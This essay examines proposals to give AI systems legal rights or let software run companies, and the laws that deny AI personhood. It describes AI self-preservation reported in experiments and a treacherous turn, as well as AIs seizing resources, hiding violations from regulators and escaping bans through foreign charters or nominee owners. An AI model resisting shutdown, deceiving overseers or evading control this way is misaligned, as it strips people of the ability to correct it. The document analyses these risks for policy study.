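| Expected exchanges | Total gain from trade | Confidence needed that the other side will trade |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 9% |

Contracts therefore do little for two parties unless they expect a long relationship. The model also leaves out discounting, which means counting future gains for less than present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed, but this is true only if the discount is very small. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance after each exchange that trade will end for some outside reason, such as a new government repealing the AI's rights. There would be 1,000 exchanges on average, worth 3,000 in total, and attacking would be better however patient the AI was. For trade to be better with these payoffs, the chance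 would have to be below 0.06%.

Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between humans. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In one experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Studies of war have generally found that countries with closer economic ties fight less. These findings support the general idea, but Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 despite being major trading partners. Also, none of the evidence concerns a trading partner that might one day be able to do without the other.

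### Whether an AI would still need people

Trade can help keep peace between people and AIs only if people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that human work could remain valuable even to an AI that was better at every task, because of comparative advantage. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her tax return in half an hour, while her accountant, Betty, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice still gains by hiring Betty, because doing the work herself would cost her $500 in lost fees.

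An AI might hire people for the same reason. Suppose the prime-number AI is short of advanced chips. Controlling a repair robot would take up chips it could use to find primes, so it might pay people to maintain its servers. People can live without those chips but not without energy. If the AI were short of energy instead, Salib and Goldstein think it would do better to seize the power supply and let humans "starve in the dark".

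Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage. Betty can pay her rent with $300, but an AI might value an hour of human work at less than the cost of feeding the worker. And although the theory shows that Alice gains by hiring Betty, it doesn't show that she gains more than she would by robbing her.

An AI sure of winning a war with little loss would have no reason to keep bargaining. Salib and Goldstein accept this objection, and write that with such a system "We are dead either way." They reply that the AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful. It would need to win before people could destroy the things it wanted, and have nothing to gain from human work afterwards. They suggest making an attack more harmful to the AI with an emergency system that could cripple production of advanced chips. This might deter an AI, but people would have to live with the risk of triggering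 the system by mistake.

### Wealth and power

Trade might itself make an AI strong enough to defeat humanity, because the AI could spend its earnings on weapons, political influence, or research that improved its abilities. Salib and Goldstein concede that rights would then have made things worse, since people might have defeated the original system but would have no hope against the richer, stronger system it became.

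Their own example of a costly war helps show how peace could deteriorate. The war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side expects to get 40% by fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each more than 40%.

Now suppose that after ten years of trade the AI would have a 90% chance of winning a war. It would expect to end up with 72% of resources if it fought, and people would expect 8%. Both sides could accept a peaceful division that left people with anywhere from 8% to 28%. War would still be wasteful, but people could lose most of what they had even if there were no war.

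If people foresaw this, they might prefer to fight immediately for an expected 40% share. Even the best later bargain would be worth less than that unless trade increased total resources by about 43%. However, people would presumably accept a much smaller share to avoid an even chance of destruction, so the case for peace is stronger than these percentages suggest.

Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to an AI's rights. An AI could lose its right to trade if it improved its abilities without human oversight or invested in weapons or political influence. It might have to report how it used its computing power and share copies of its model with regulators. They would also deny it general rights to privacy and reproduction, since a program that could copy itself freely might soon outnumber humans. These duties address the right danger, but regulators would have to detect violations by a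 system with good reasons to hide them, and act before it became too strong to punish.

Salib and Goldstein argue that, at worst, rights would delay a conflict that would otherwise happen immediately. This follows because their model makes war practically certain without rights. But if developers could keep the system under control, giving it property would create a new danger. It may be hard to know which case applies, since Salib and Goldstein expect that nobody will know exactly when moderately powerful systems are about to arrive. They would rather grant rights too early than too late.

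They think the best argument against early rights is that granting them might be irreversible. Once AIs had employees, customers and creditors, many people would lose money if a legislature took the rights away. This is a serious problem for the whole case for legal status, because an AI can count on thousands of future exchanges only if its rights are hard to withdraw, and that would also make it hard for people to correct a mistake.

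Salib and Goldstein's reasoning points towards something like an algorithmic entity, because it requires property that no human owner can confiscate. It gives little support to a company whose humans merely use AI, or to an AI-run company whose owner can take its earnings at any time, because an AI in either position could neither rely on keeping the computing time it had earned nor sue the owner who took it. But they would supervise the AI much more closely than the law supervises an ordinary LLC. They also see little safety benefit in giving rights to weak systems, so their argument does not justify letting a vending-machine program own itself.

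### The A-corp and the problem of telling AIs apart

Salib, Goldstein and the law professor Yonathan Arbel propose the A-corp, which would still have a human owner. They want it to solve two problems of identification. "Thin" identity means connecting an AI's act to a human who can be held responsible for it. "Thick" identity means telling one AI agent from another, so that a penalty affects the agent that misbehaved.

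Suppose the program running a vending company starts ten copies of itself and hires a program from another supplier to buy stock. One of these programs secretly accepts stale snacks in return for computing time for its own project. Making the owner compensate the customers may not prevent another such deal, because the owner could hardly check every message between the programs.

Arbel and colleagues compare this to a murder by a Walmart employee. The law may hold the company responsible if it encouraged the crime or hired carelessly, but it also punishes the employee, who could have prevented the murder most easily. To do the same with AIs, a court must know where one agent ends and another begins.

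The paper illustrates the difficulty with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If courts always punish Anna for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about her sister, Betty has no reason to behave. But suppose the twins are content as long as either gets what she wants. Anna would then gladly take the blame, and a court would have to punish both to have any effect. Ten copies of a program that share a goal are like the twins in this second case.

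An A-corp would have an identifiable human owner and an AI manager. The owner would give the manager a secure digital certificate, and the law would attribute an act to the company only if it carried that certificate. The manager could give other programs limited permissions, such as to spend up to $500 on stock. A supplier or investigator could trace any certified contract to the company and its owner.

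This solves the thin problem well for contracts, because a supplier can refuse to deal with a program that has no certificate. It helps less with break-ins, since a program can guess a password without one. Arbel and colleagues therefore suggest making the system compulsory at points that AIs would find hard to avoid, such as access to computing power.

Arbel and colleagues' solution to the thick problem relies on the company's property. An AI needs computing power and money to achieve almost any goal, and the A-corp would hold them. If the manager gave full access to a program with different goals, that program could spend the company's money on its own projects or commit a crime for which the company would pay, so the manager would have an incentive to test other programs and audit what they did. Arbel and colleagues also expect that companies that chose their programs badly would run out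 of money and close, and that the survivors would tend to pursue consistent goals. A court could then fine such a company and expect the programs in charge to take more care, even if none of them valued obeying the law for its own sake.

Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour as legal penalties change. The simulation is useful evidence that models can respond to incentives, but it doesn't show that a company made up of many programs would respond the same way for years.

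The selection argument is weaker as a claim about safety. A badly run company may hurt many people before it fails, and the companies that survive will be good at keeping their resources but not necessarily harmless. Hiding crimes well would also help a company survive. Consistent goals make a company easier to deter, but they also make it better at carrying out a long and harmful plan. A company with few assets may have little to lose from a fine, as in the case of the untested sandwiches.

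AI researchers also worry about a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to win. An A-corp's manager might obey the law for years because fines would reduce its resources, and then stop when fines no longer mattered.

If the human owner can withdraw the profits and replace the AI manager, a fine mainly takes the owner's money, and the AI may have little reason to care. Removing these powers gives the AI more at stake but leaves the owner less able to prevent harm. A possible compromise is to let the AI use a fixed share of the profits for its own purposes, while the owner keeps the power to dismiss it.

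The A-corp proposal is thus an argument for AI-run companies with human owners. Arbel and colleagues say that it turns earlier analyses such as LoPucki's "on their head", which overstates the disagreement. An A-corp whose owner could still dismiss the manager would not be an algorithmic entity in LoPucki's sense. A law that required every AI-run company to have an identifiable human owner would forbid the ownerless companies that Bayern designed.

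### The precautionary case for conditional personhood

In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026), Karsten Brensing argues for legal status on the grounds that nobody can tell whether an advanced AI system is conscious or has interests of its own. Recognising a system that had neither would waste resources and create legal complications, but failing to recognise one that did could lead to suffering and perhaps a conflict that threatened human existence. Brensing considers the second mistake much worse, and concludes that precaution favours a limited form of legal personhood. His contact address is at the AGI Rights Project, so he writes as an advocate as well as an analyst.

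His proposal uses two companies. An AI would run an operating company, which could own property and make contracts. A holding company under a human's control would own and direct the operating company, and could veto decisions or shut the AI down. The operating company would publish quarterly reports and undergo annual audits. A crime or serious security breach would immediately suspend the AI's control.

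Half the net profits would go to research, legal initiatives and political advocacy, including for the possible recognition of artificial entities. The operating company would keep the other half to stay stable and expand its capabilities. Brensing describes a pilot with companies in Cyprus as "currently under development" and reports no results yet.

When he compares the two mistakes, he counts a threat to human existence as a possible harm of refusing legal status, but not of granting it. But if legal status could help a hostile AI gain power, as LoPucki fears, either mistake could be catastrophic, and a legislature could not choose between them on the basis of precaution alone.

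The proposal also does little for an AI that can suffer, because the company would hold the legal rights and the human in charge of the holding company could still switch the AI off. A better reason to favour the design is that victims could sue the company and a human could still intervene. That reason applies whether or not the AI is conscious, and it supports an AI-run company with a human owner but not an algorithmic entity.

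Brensing presents the arrangement as reversible, though he admits that legal personhood is "not trivially reversible" because it creates contracts, property claims and precedents. The owner of a single pilot company could probably close it easily, but a legislature would find it harder to withdraw permission from thousands of such companies, particularly if they had been spending part of their profits on a campaign for recognition.

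### Researchers who warn against AI rights

Salib and Goldstein cite the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's warnings about AI as a reason to prepare for disaster, but unlike them, he opposes giving AIs rights. He told the Guardian in December 2025 that it would be a huge mistake. Advanced models had already shown signs of self-preservation in experiments, he said, and rights could prevent people from shutting them down. He compared the idea to granting citizenship to aliens who turned out to have hostile intentions.

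In August 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, warned that people would become so convinced that AI systems were conscious that they would campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. He urged developers not to build systems that encouraged this belief. His warning applies mainly to Brensing's argument, because Salib and Goldstein base theirs on how AIs behave and say it holds whether or not AIs are conscious.

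Bengio's objection challenges Salib and Goldstein more directly, because they want an AI to be able to claim damages from people who destroy it. They could reply that an AI with no such protection has more reason to resist shutdown. This reply is persuasive only if the AI has a real chance of resisting. While people can still reliably switch a system off, they don't need to bargain with it, and a right against shutdown would weaken a safeguard that works.

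The objection is weaker against an A-corp or Brensing's pair of companies, because a human could keep the power to stop the AI in both. But Brensing also wants arbitrary shutdowns to have legal and reputational consequences. These might make the person in charge hesitate in an emergency, when it could be unclear whether a shutdown was arbitrary or necessary.

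## Whether limits on autonomous entities could be enforced

A rule requiring every AI-run company to have a human who can stop it protects nobody if founders can register elsewhere or name a human who doesn't exist. Bayern first wrote that legislatures could "easily amend" the LLC statutes, and in 2019 added that they could repeal the relevant provisions. LoPucki replies that Bayern never says what the amendment would be, and that it would have little effect anyway. He sees three obstacles: software could use many kinds of company, companies can move from one government's law to another's, and governments don't know who controls the companies they register.

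### The number of laws to change

A legislature could pass a short amendment that deletes the provisions letting an LLC continue without members and requires at least one human at the end of every chain of owners. A founder might then use a corporation or a partnership instead, so the legislature would do better to pass one law covering every kind of company it registers. States including Idaho and Utah have already passed laws that deny AI legal personhood.

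Other countries are harder to deal with. LoPucki examined the company laws of Germany, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, the Cayman Islands, Japan, India, China and Ras Al Khaimah, a free trade zone in the United Arab Emirates. None allowed a company without members, but all let one company be the controlling member of another. Five also required a human representative, but LoPucki thought that only Switzerland and China gave that person independent authority. An Indian limited liability partnership, for example, must name two humans, but the statute makes them responsible only for filing documents and for penalties.

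He concludes that controlling such entities would mean amending thousands of laws. This overstates the work for any one government, which can cover all the companies it registers with a single statute. But that statute would not govern companies registered by other governments.

### Chartered in one state, trading in another

Under the internal affairs doctrine, American states normally leave a company's internal governance to the state that chartered it. If one state let software run a company without humans and another forbade it, a founder could charter a vending company in the permissive state and put all fifty of its machines in the strict one.

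The strict state's ban applies only to companies it charters. The state will normally ask the vending company to register as an outside company, name an agent to receive legal papers and pay a fee. If a landlord asks the strict state's courts whether the program had authority to sign a lease, those courts will apply the permissive state's law and find that it did. The strict state also cannot dissolve the company, because only the chartering state can.

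The doctrine has a sensible purpose, since a company that trades in fifty states could not follow fifty different rules on who elects its directors. But LoPucki argues that it reaches well beyond relations among owners and managers. The chartering state also decides whether a human must take part at all, what the founder must disclose, and how much of that information the police can see. People in the strict state are affected by these decisions but had no vote on them.

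Some states make exceptions to the internal affairs doctrine. California applies parts of its company law to outside companies that do most of their business there, and New York applies its rules on directors' liability. LoPucki thinks these exceptions would hardly affect an algorithmic entity, since they concern matters such as shareholder meetings. A strict state could write a new exception that required human control, but opponents would probably challenge it in court, because Delaware's highest court has held that the US Constitution requires the doctrine.

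European Union law can have a similar effect. In *Centros* (1999), Denmark had refused to register a branch of a British company that did no business in Britain and had avoided Denmark's minimum capital rule. The EU's Court of Justice held that Denmark had to register the branch, although it could still act against fraud. Britain has since left the EU, but the principle still applies among its members.

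### Competition for company charters

Governments have a financial reason to be permissive. Company fees and taxes supplied 27% of Delaware's budget in 2004. The legal scholar Roberta Romano called the competition between states for this income the "genius of American corporate law" because it makes them respond to what investors want. LoPucki answers that buyers of company charters want as few restrictions as possible, so the government with the fewest restrictions will win their business.

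His argument explains why Delaware resists disclosing who owns its companies, since many of its customers value secrecy. It is less convincing about a narrow ban on companies without humans, because so few customers want one that Delaware would lose little by refusing them. Delaware could have more to lose if AI-run companies became common, and it has already begun to compete with Argentina for them.

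There is also evidence that governments can tighten their rules despite competition. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) scored the laws of 61 jurisdictions on banking secrecy, customer checks, ownership records and related subjects from 1990 to 2015. By 2015, even the lowest-scoring jurisdictions had stricter rules on paper than most of the highest-scoring ones had in 1990. Offshore centres, many of which had profited from secrecy, had overtaken most large economies in the strictness of their rules.

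Much of the pressure came from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Findley and colleagues think its success refutes the belief that competition for mobile capital must weaken regulation. This counts against LoPucki's claim that charter competition makes reform impossible. But the change took decades, and large countries could pressure small islands more easily than anyone could pressure the United States.

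### Moving to a refuge

An existing company can also move to another jurisdiction if its government becomes strict. The vending company could do this without moving its machines. It could sell its assets to a new company elsewhere and dissolve, merge into a foreign company, or convert, which means filing papers to become a company of another state while remaining the same legal person. Delaware and Nevada also let a foreign company register with them while it still exists at home, so it can move there if its own government turns hostile.

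Six of the eight jurisdictions that LoPucki examined had at least one route in and out. Japan and China had none.

A program could also prepare for a ban by setting up companies in several places. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions, each with a 90% chance of banning algorithmic entities. A program with a company in each would expect 10 × 0.1 = 1 to survive. This is an average, so it doesn't guarantee a survivor. If the ten decisions are independent, the chance that all ten adopt the ban is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, which leaves a 65% chance of at least one refuge. The chance rises quickly with the number of governments:

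| Governments deciding | Chance of a refuge if each is 90% likely to ban | Chance of a refuge if each is 99% likely to ban |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 50 | 99% | 39% |
| 200 | Almost 100% | 87% |

The decisions would probably not be independent. If ten governments always made the same decision, there would be a 90% chance that all of them banned the entities and only a 10% chance of a refuge, even though the expected number of governments allowing them would still be one. Competition for charters would make a refuge more likely, because the last government to allow the entities would collect all the fees. If one government always held out for this reason, a refuge would be certain.

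Bayern's technique needs to work in only one US state, but Congress could pass a law that applies in all fifty. Other countries could still offer refuge. The benefit to the vending company would depend on whether the rest of the world let it trade, since a small island would be a small market for its machines.

### Finding out who is in control

Enforcing a ban also requires knowing which companies have no human in charge. The FATF's standards define a beneficial owner as a human who ultimately owns or controls a company. If the law required every company to name its beneficial owner, an algorithmic entity would have to disclose that it had none or lie, as it would at a bank. LoPucki thinks this requirement would probably be the best way to detect such entities. Investigators could question the person named, and LoPucki cites a report that front men usually confess when the police arrive.

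When LoPucki was writing, Delaware did not ask who controlled a company. Its records named the person who filed the papers, an agent to receive lawsuits and sometimes a director or officer, none of whom had to know who was in control. LoPucki was able to file an annual report online for BA 230 Corporation, his company without a board, without naming a director. The state continued to list the company as in good standing.

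Other countries' records can also fail to identify a company's owners. An investigator who obtains the names of a company's shareholders may find that they are companies in two more countries, and those countries may keep no ownership records. A founder can also buy a "shelf company" that a dealer formed in advance. American law did not require the dealer to record the buyer's name.

Bayern adds that founders could lie. An operating agreement is a private document, so an opponent would have to discover that software was in charge and then prove it. The founder could rewrite the agreement before a judge saw it or misdescribe how the company worked. Two companies that own each other could be in different states, which would complicate a lawsuit. The easiest option would be to give a false name for the company's member. Bayern concludes that we probably "could not stop algorithms from engaging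 in basic legal relationships".

He is right that such lies would be hard to detect, but they would also make the company less useful to the program. If the named member is a real person, the law treats that person as the owner, who could dismiss the program and take the money. The program could not go to court without revealing the fraud. If the person doesn't exist, the company has the same weakness that LoPucki finds in a false human identity.

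A ban could reduce the danger even if some entities escaped it, because a false filing cannot give a program a lasting, lawful identity. However, the ban would work best against honest founders. A donor who wanted a charity to follow fixed criteria would probably obey it, but an extortionist would break it and hide the violation along with the extortion.

### Experiments with anonymous companies

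The political scientist Jason Sharman tested how easily a stranger could buy an anonymous company. LoPucki reports that Sharman emailed 54 company-formation firms in 22 countries and asked for a company and a bank account for an invented consulting business. Of the 45 that sent valid replies, 28 wanted certified proof of his identity. The other 17 accepted a credit card and a postal address. Five of these would also arrange a bank account without certified identification.

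Sharman then bought two companies. One, in the Seychelles, had a nominee director, but the Cypriot bank that opened its account asked him to prove his identity. The other, a Nevada corporation, had a nominee director and nominee shareholders, and its founding documents did not name him. One of the five largest American banks gave it an online account after he supplied a scan of his driver's licence, which showed an old address.

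He and his colleagues then ran a much larger experiment in 2010 and 2011. LoPucki reports that they sent 7,462 requests to 3,773 providers in 181 countries, while Findley and colleagues count 7,146 approaches. The emails came from 21 fictitious consultants who said they wanted to limit their liability, pay less tax and keep their business confidential. Each asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the provider needed. The researchers approached each provider twice, at least three months apart, and randomly varied the customer's nationality and other details to see whether riskier customers met more resistance.

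Almost half the providers did not ask for government-issued photo identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. These figures are best read as shares of the providers that replied, because many never answered. The providers also took little notice of how risky the customer seemed.

*Anonymous shell companies*, by Allred, Findley and colleagues, used data from 1,639 firms in 176 countries and found that firms in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, followed the rules less often than those in developing countries. Good Authority's *For research we pretended to be crooks and terrorists* describes a radio journalist's similar experience in 2012. A firm in Belize insisted on identification, while one in Delaware supplied a company without asking any questions.

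Findley and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, with a pool of more than 6,000 providers and 5,400 comparable approaches. Governments had tightened their rules in the meantime, but the researchers found no improvement in providers' behavior, and possibly a decline. This is the best evidence for LoPucki's pessimism, because it suggests that strict rules can have little effect on what providers do.

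The fictitious customers existed only as email accounts, and a program could easily run such accounts by itself. But the large experiments recorded what providers said they would require and did not complete the purchases. Sharman did complete two purchases, using a real person's documents. A program would have to borrow or forge such documents, though forgery has become easier since then. Founders can also avoid providers altogether by filing directly with a government.

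### Ownership registers since 2018

LoPucki did not expect the United States to require companies to name their beneficial owners, and cited an estimate that a 2016 bill to require this had a 1% chance of passing. Congress passed such a requirement in January 2021, in the Corporate Transparency Act. From 2024, most small companies were supposed to tell the Treasury who owned at least a quarter of the company or had substantial control over it. The Treasury expected about 32 million companies to report. Deliberately giving a false name could lead to two years in prison.

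After several court challenges, the Treasury issued a rule in March 2025 that exempted every company formed in the United States from this requirement. Only foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report, and they did not have to name American owners. Under this rule, a Delaware LLC that software controls does not have to tell the Treasury about any human.

A federal appeals court upheld the Act itself in December 2025, so a future administration could restore the wider duty by issuing a new rule. LoPucki wrongly predicted that Congress would not act, but the political resistance he described undid most of the Act's effect.

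The European Union has kept its registers. In 2015 it required member states to create them, and it later opened them to the public, but in 2022 the Court of Justice struck down general public access on privacy grounds. Legislation passed in 2024 requires governments to give access to journalists, campaigners and others with a legitimate interest by July 2026. Banks and other regulated businesses must report entries that don't match what they know about a customer.

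If a company cannot identify a human owner, EU rules let it list its senior managers in these registers instead. A company controlled by software could therefore list a real person acting as a nominee director, and the register would not show that a program told the director what to do.

Britain has required company directors and controlling owners to verify their identities since November 2025. This makes it harder to register an invented person, but it doesn't show whether a real one makes any decisions. Companies could also be required to state whether a human can overrule their software. If a company lied, prosecutors would have a specific false statement to prove, instead of a long argument about who was in control.

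### Where limits could still work

LoPucki thinks governments would need four reforms to prevent algorithmic entities or control those that already existed:

1. Laws that regulate advanced AI directly, by requiring certain features in its programming and checking that developers have installed them.
2. A ban on control of legal entities by algorithms.
3. A requirement that all entities reveal their beneficial owners.
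4. Automated cooperation between countries to trace international payments in real time, which would require changes to treaties.

LoPucki doubts that governments could do all this in time to prevent a catastrophe. The list is a reasonable account of what it would take to eliminate such entities, but a government could reduce the harm they cause by doing much less. He also assumes that governments will fail to regulate algorithms directly. He acknowledges that they might succeed, but says that judging this would require a technical analysis outside the scope of his article.

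The strict state in the vending example has considerable power within its territory. It could require anyone who operates food machines there to name a local person who can switch them off, even if the company is chartered elsewhere. American states already have a similar rule for pharmacies, which must put a licensed pharmacist in charge even if an out-of-state company owns them. Such a rule regulates how a business operates without changing the company's internal governance. If the vending company disobeyed, the state could fine it or seize the machines.

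LoPucki accepts that governments can seize local assets and set conditions for doing business, but says they have seldom used these powers to regulate entities from elsewhere. American states are also barred from discriminating against businesses from other states or burdening interstate trade too heavily. A rule that treated local and outside companies alike would have a fair chance of surviving in court. In 2023, the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although almost all the pork sold there came from other states.

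Courts can also act where the harm occurs. A customer who got sick from a sandwich could normally sue in the strict state under that state's injury law. Even if nobody appeared for the company, the court could order the sale of its machines to pay the damages. The chartering state's law would matter again if the customer tried to collect from an owner, because many courts use that law to decide whether an owner is liable for the company's debts.

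Banks have more to lose than company registries if they fail to check a customer. Since 2018, American banks have had to identify at least one human who controls a company customer, and the 2025 change to ownership reporting did not remove this duty. TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion in 2024 after failing to stop money laundering. Even so, banks' checks are unreliable. The FATF's executive secretary, whom Findley and colleagues quote, said in 2019 that banks' preventive measures had a "100% failure rate", because staff filled in the forms without looking for real risks.

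Cryptocurrency can let a program avoid banks, but the program still needs a computer. Wherever a company was chartered, a cloud provider or AI developer could refuse it service unless it named a responsible human, and could close the account if that human did not exist. A company that ran an open model on its own computers would escape this check, but the police could still seize the computers if they found them in a country willing to act.

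## Laws that deny AI legal status or company office

In 2022 Idaho became the first American state to declare by statute that artificial intelligence cannot be a legal person. Utah passed a similar law in 2024, and legislators elsewhere have since proposed also barring AI from owning property or managing a company. Such bans attract little opposition. Oklahoma's House, for example, voted 94 to 2 for one in 2026, according to LexBlog. But a law that only denies AI personhood does not stop a company from following a program's decisions, because the company is already a legal person.

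### The laws in force

The Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects". It also preserves the status of any corporation or other entity that Idaho law recognised before July 1, 2022.

Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, explains the origin of the second sentence. The sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, first proposed to deny personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects" without exception. Because humans are animals and a corporation is arguably an inanimate object, that wording could have denied personhood to both. Within a week she introduced a version with the word "nonhuman" and the exception for companies.

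The Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) forbids any "governmental entity" from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI, lakes, plants, weather or astronomical objects. The ban applies to courts, rule-making agencies and the legislature, though a later legislature could repeal it. Unlike Idaho, Utah defines legal personhood. The definition covers the rights and obligations of an individual or of any other person under state law, so it includes the capacities to own property, make contracts and sue.

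The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, sued over the Utah law in January 2025, arguing in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) that the law was vague and unconstitutional. A trial court dismissed the case that May because it considered the dispute unsuitable for a court to decide, which left the constitutional question open.

Tennessee's legislature passed a third law, SB 837, in April 2026. According to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026), it excludes AI from the legal definitions of "human being," "life," and "natural person." The same site's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed it. In law, a "natural person" is a human. An LLC is a legal person but not a natural person, so excluding AI from that term does not by itself prevent it from becoming another kind of legal person.

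North Dakota's law only defines "person" for interpreting other statutes, though the original bill would have denied personhood to both AI and corporations. Liebman shows that SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* is mistaken in counting North Dakota among the states with a ban.

### Bills that go further

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in September 2025, would declare AI systems "nonsentient", deny them personhood and marriage, and bar them from owning property or serving as a director or manager. It would also make owners and users responsible for harm the systems cause. The bill's official page, the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* (2025), lists three committee hearings that autumn and no vote by July 2026. The bill will lapse at the end of 2026 unless both chambers pass it.

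Missouri legislators introduced several very similar versions of an "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act". LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) records that a House committee voted 9 to 0 for one of them in March 2026. The Missouri Senate's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate Bill No. 1012* shows that a Senate committee added the act to a wider AI bill. A House committee took testimony on that bill on May 12, but the bill got no further. Ungovr's *Missouri* (2026) lists only one AI provision as passing that session, a ban on advertising AI as able to provide therapy.

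Oklahoma's HB 3546, a simpler personhood ban, passed the House by a large majority but stalled in the state Senate in 2026. Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) mentions similar legislation in Washington and South Carolina. In April 2026, Liebman counted only Idaho's and Utah's bans as enacted, so Washington and South Carolina had at most proposals at that time.

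The table compares the texts for Idaho, Utah and Ohio, and published summaries for the other three.

| Law or bill | Status | Denies AI personhood | Bars AI from owning property | Bars AI as manager or director | Makes others liable for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | In force since 2022 | Yes | By implication | No | No |
| Utah | In force since 2024 | Yes | By implication | No | No |
| Tennessee SB 837 | Reported signed in 2026 | Excludes AI from "natural person" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
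| Ohio HB 469 | In House committee, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Owners and users, including companies |
| Oklahoma HB 3546 | Stalled in Senate, 2026 | Yes | By implication | Not mentioned | The sponsor's aim |
| Missouri SB 859 | Failed, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Owners and users |

### What the sponsors wanted

Fear of AI had little to do with the first two laws. Nichols told Idaho's legislators that the farming industry had raised the subject with her because it worried about rights for animals. She also warned that campaigners were using personhood to stop people from exploiting natural resources. Her example about AI was a planned brothel in Texas whose robots were supposedly about to receive workers' rights. The sponsor of Utah's law complained that environmentalists used personhood "as a weapon". The votes are therefore almost no evidence of whether legislators share LoPucki's fear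 of software-controlled companies.

The later sponsors were thinking about AI. Claggett told Fox News that he wanted a legal framework in place before "bad actors start exploiting legal loopholes", and that a human should be liable for any misconduct. Landymore's *Ohio Seeks to Ban Human-AI Marriage* reports that Claggett also wanted to keep a human in charge of the technology. Even the ban on marriage had a practical purpose, since a spouse can gain power over their partner's money and medical treatment.

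Representative Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, was mainly worried that companies would shift blame to AI. He told Public Radio Tulsa that a company whose self-driving car crashed might say the AI was responsible. In the Oklahoma House of Representatives' press release *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026), he also argued on religious grounds that people receive their rights from their Creator, whereas machines are made by people.

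Maynard is right that companies will try to blame their software, but they can do so whether or not AI has legal personhood. Courts can reject the excuse without a ban on AI personhood, as they did when Air Canada lost its case over the chatbot. Random Lengths News' *Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Children Online From AI* (2025) describes a California law that prevents developers from defending a lawsuit by claiming that their AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule would still work if some other government recognised AI as a person.

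### Objections and the federal order

Business groups objected mostly to the longer bills. A representative of the Missouri Chamber of Commerce told a Senate committee that unclear definitions could invite lawsuits and discourage investment, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026). In *Missouri SB 1012, AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, Bos (2026) testified for the technology trade association NetChoice that the bill would create an "untenable regulatory and liability regime".

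The Chamber had an interest in saying so, but the text of Ohio's bill supports its complaint. The bill's definition of AI includes any software that can simulate "learning or problem solving", even by following fixed rules, so an old chess program would qualify. Strohacker (2025), in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, notes that the bill also defines "emergent properties" but never uses the term. The Missouri Senate's *Senate Bill No. 859* begins its definition of AI in nearly the same words as Ohio's.

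A clause about property could cause more trouble because it attributes all assets that an AI system manages to "the person responsible" for developing, deploying or operating the system. If a bank uses software to invest its customers' savings, a literal reading of the clause treats the savings as the bank's. Legislators surely didn't want this, and a judge would probably find a way around it, but someone would still have to pay for the lawsuit.

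Another objection is to the bill's declaration that AI is nonsentient, because a legislature can't settle that by vote. It can decide a program's legal status without knowing whether the program feels anything, since corporations are legal persons and aren't sentient. Anyone who shares Brensing's worry about conscious machines will object to the declaration, and deleting it would not weaken the rest of the bill.

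President Trump added a further obstacle in December 2025 when he signed an executive order against state AI laws. He told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge laws that were more than "minimally burdensome" and threatened to withhold some federal grants, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). Six months later, the White House had given no sign of suing any state or withholding money.

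An executive order can't repeal a state law, and this one seems to have had little effect on personhood bans. Tennessee passed its law four months after the order. Maynard said a lot of bills "got caught up" in Oklahoma's Senate that year, but he did not think his own bills conflicted with the order, since they did not regulate how businesses use AI. That defence is reasonable for a bill that only bans AI personhood, but it is harder to make for the Ohio bill, which would require businesses to supervise their AI systems and report serious accidents.

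### Electronic persons in Europe

The American sponsors were trying to rule out a legal status that nobody in their states had formally proposed, although there had been a proposal in Europe. In a non-binding resolution in February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to study several ways of compensating people harmed by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The most ambitious option was to eventually treat the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons".

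More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against the idea in April 2018. They thought it overestimated what robots could do and would help manufacturers escape liability. They also argued that no existing kind of legal person was a suitable model. In their view, human status would give a robot a claim to human rights such as dignity, and company status would not fit because a company has humans who represent and direct it. Bayern's technique directly challenges this last argument, since it produces a company that no human represents or directs.

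The Commission left electronic personality out of the AI strategy it published later that month. In 2019 an expert group it had appointed found no need to give AI legal personality, because the law could attribute harm from AI to existing people and organisations. Parliament came round to the same view in October 2020, when it recommended liability rules based on the premise that AI systems have no legal personality. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on those who develop and use AI and creates no legal status for the systems themselves.

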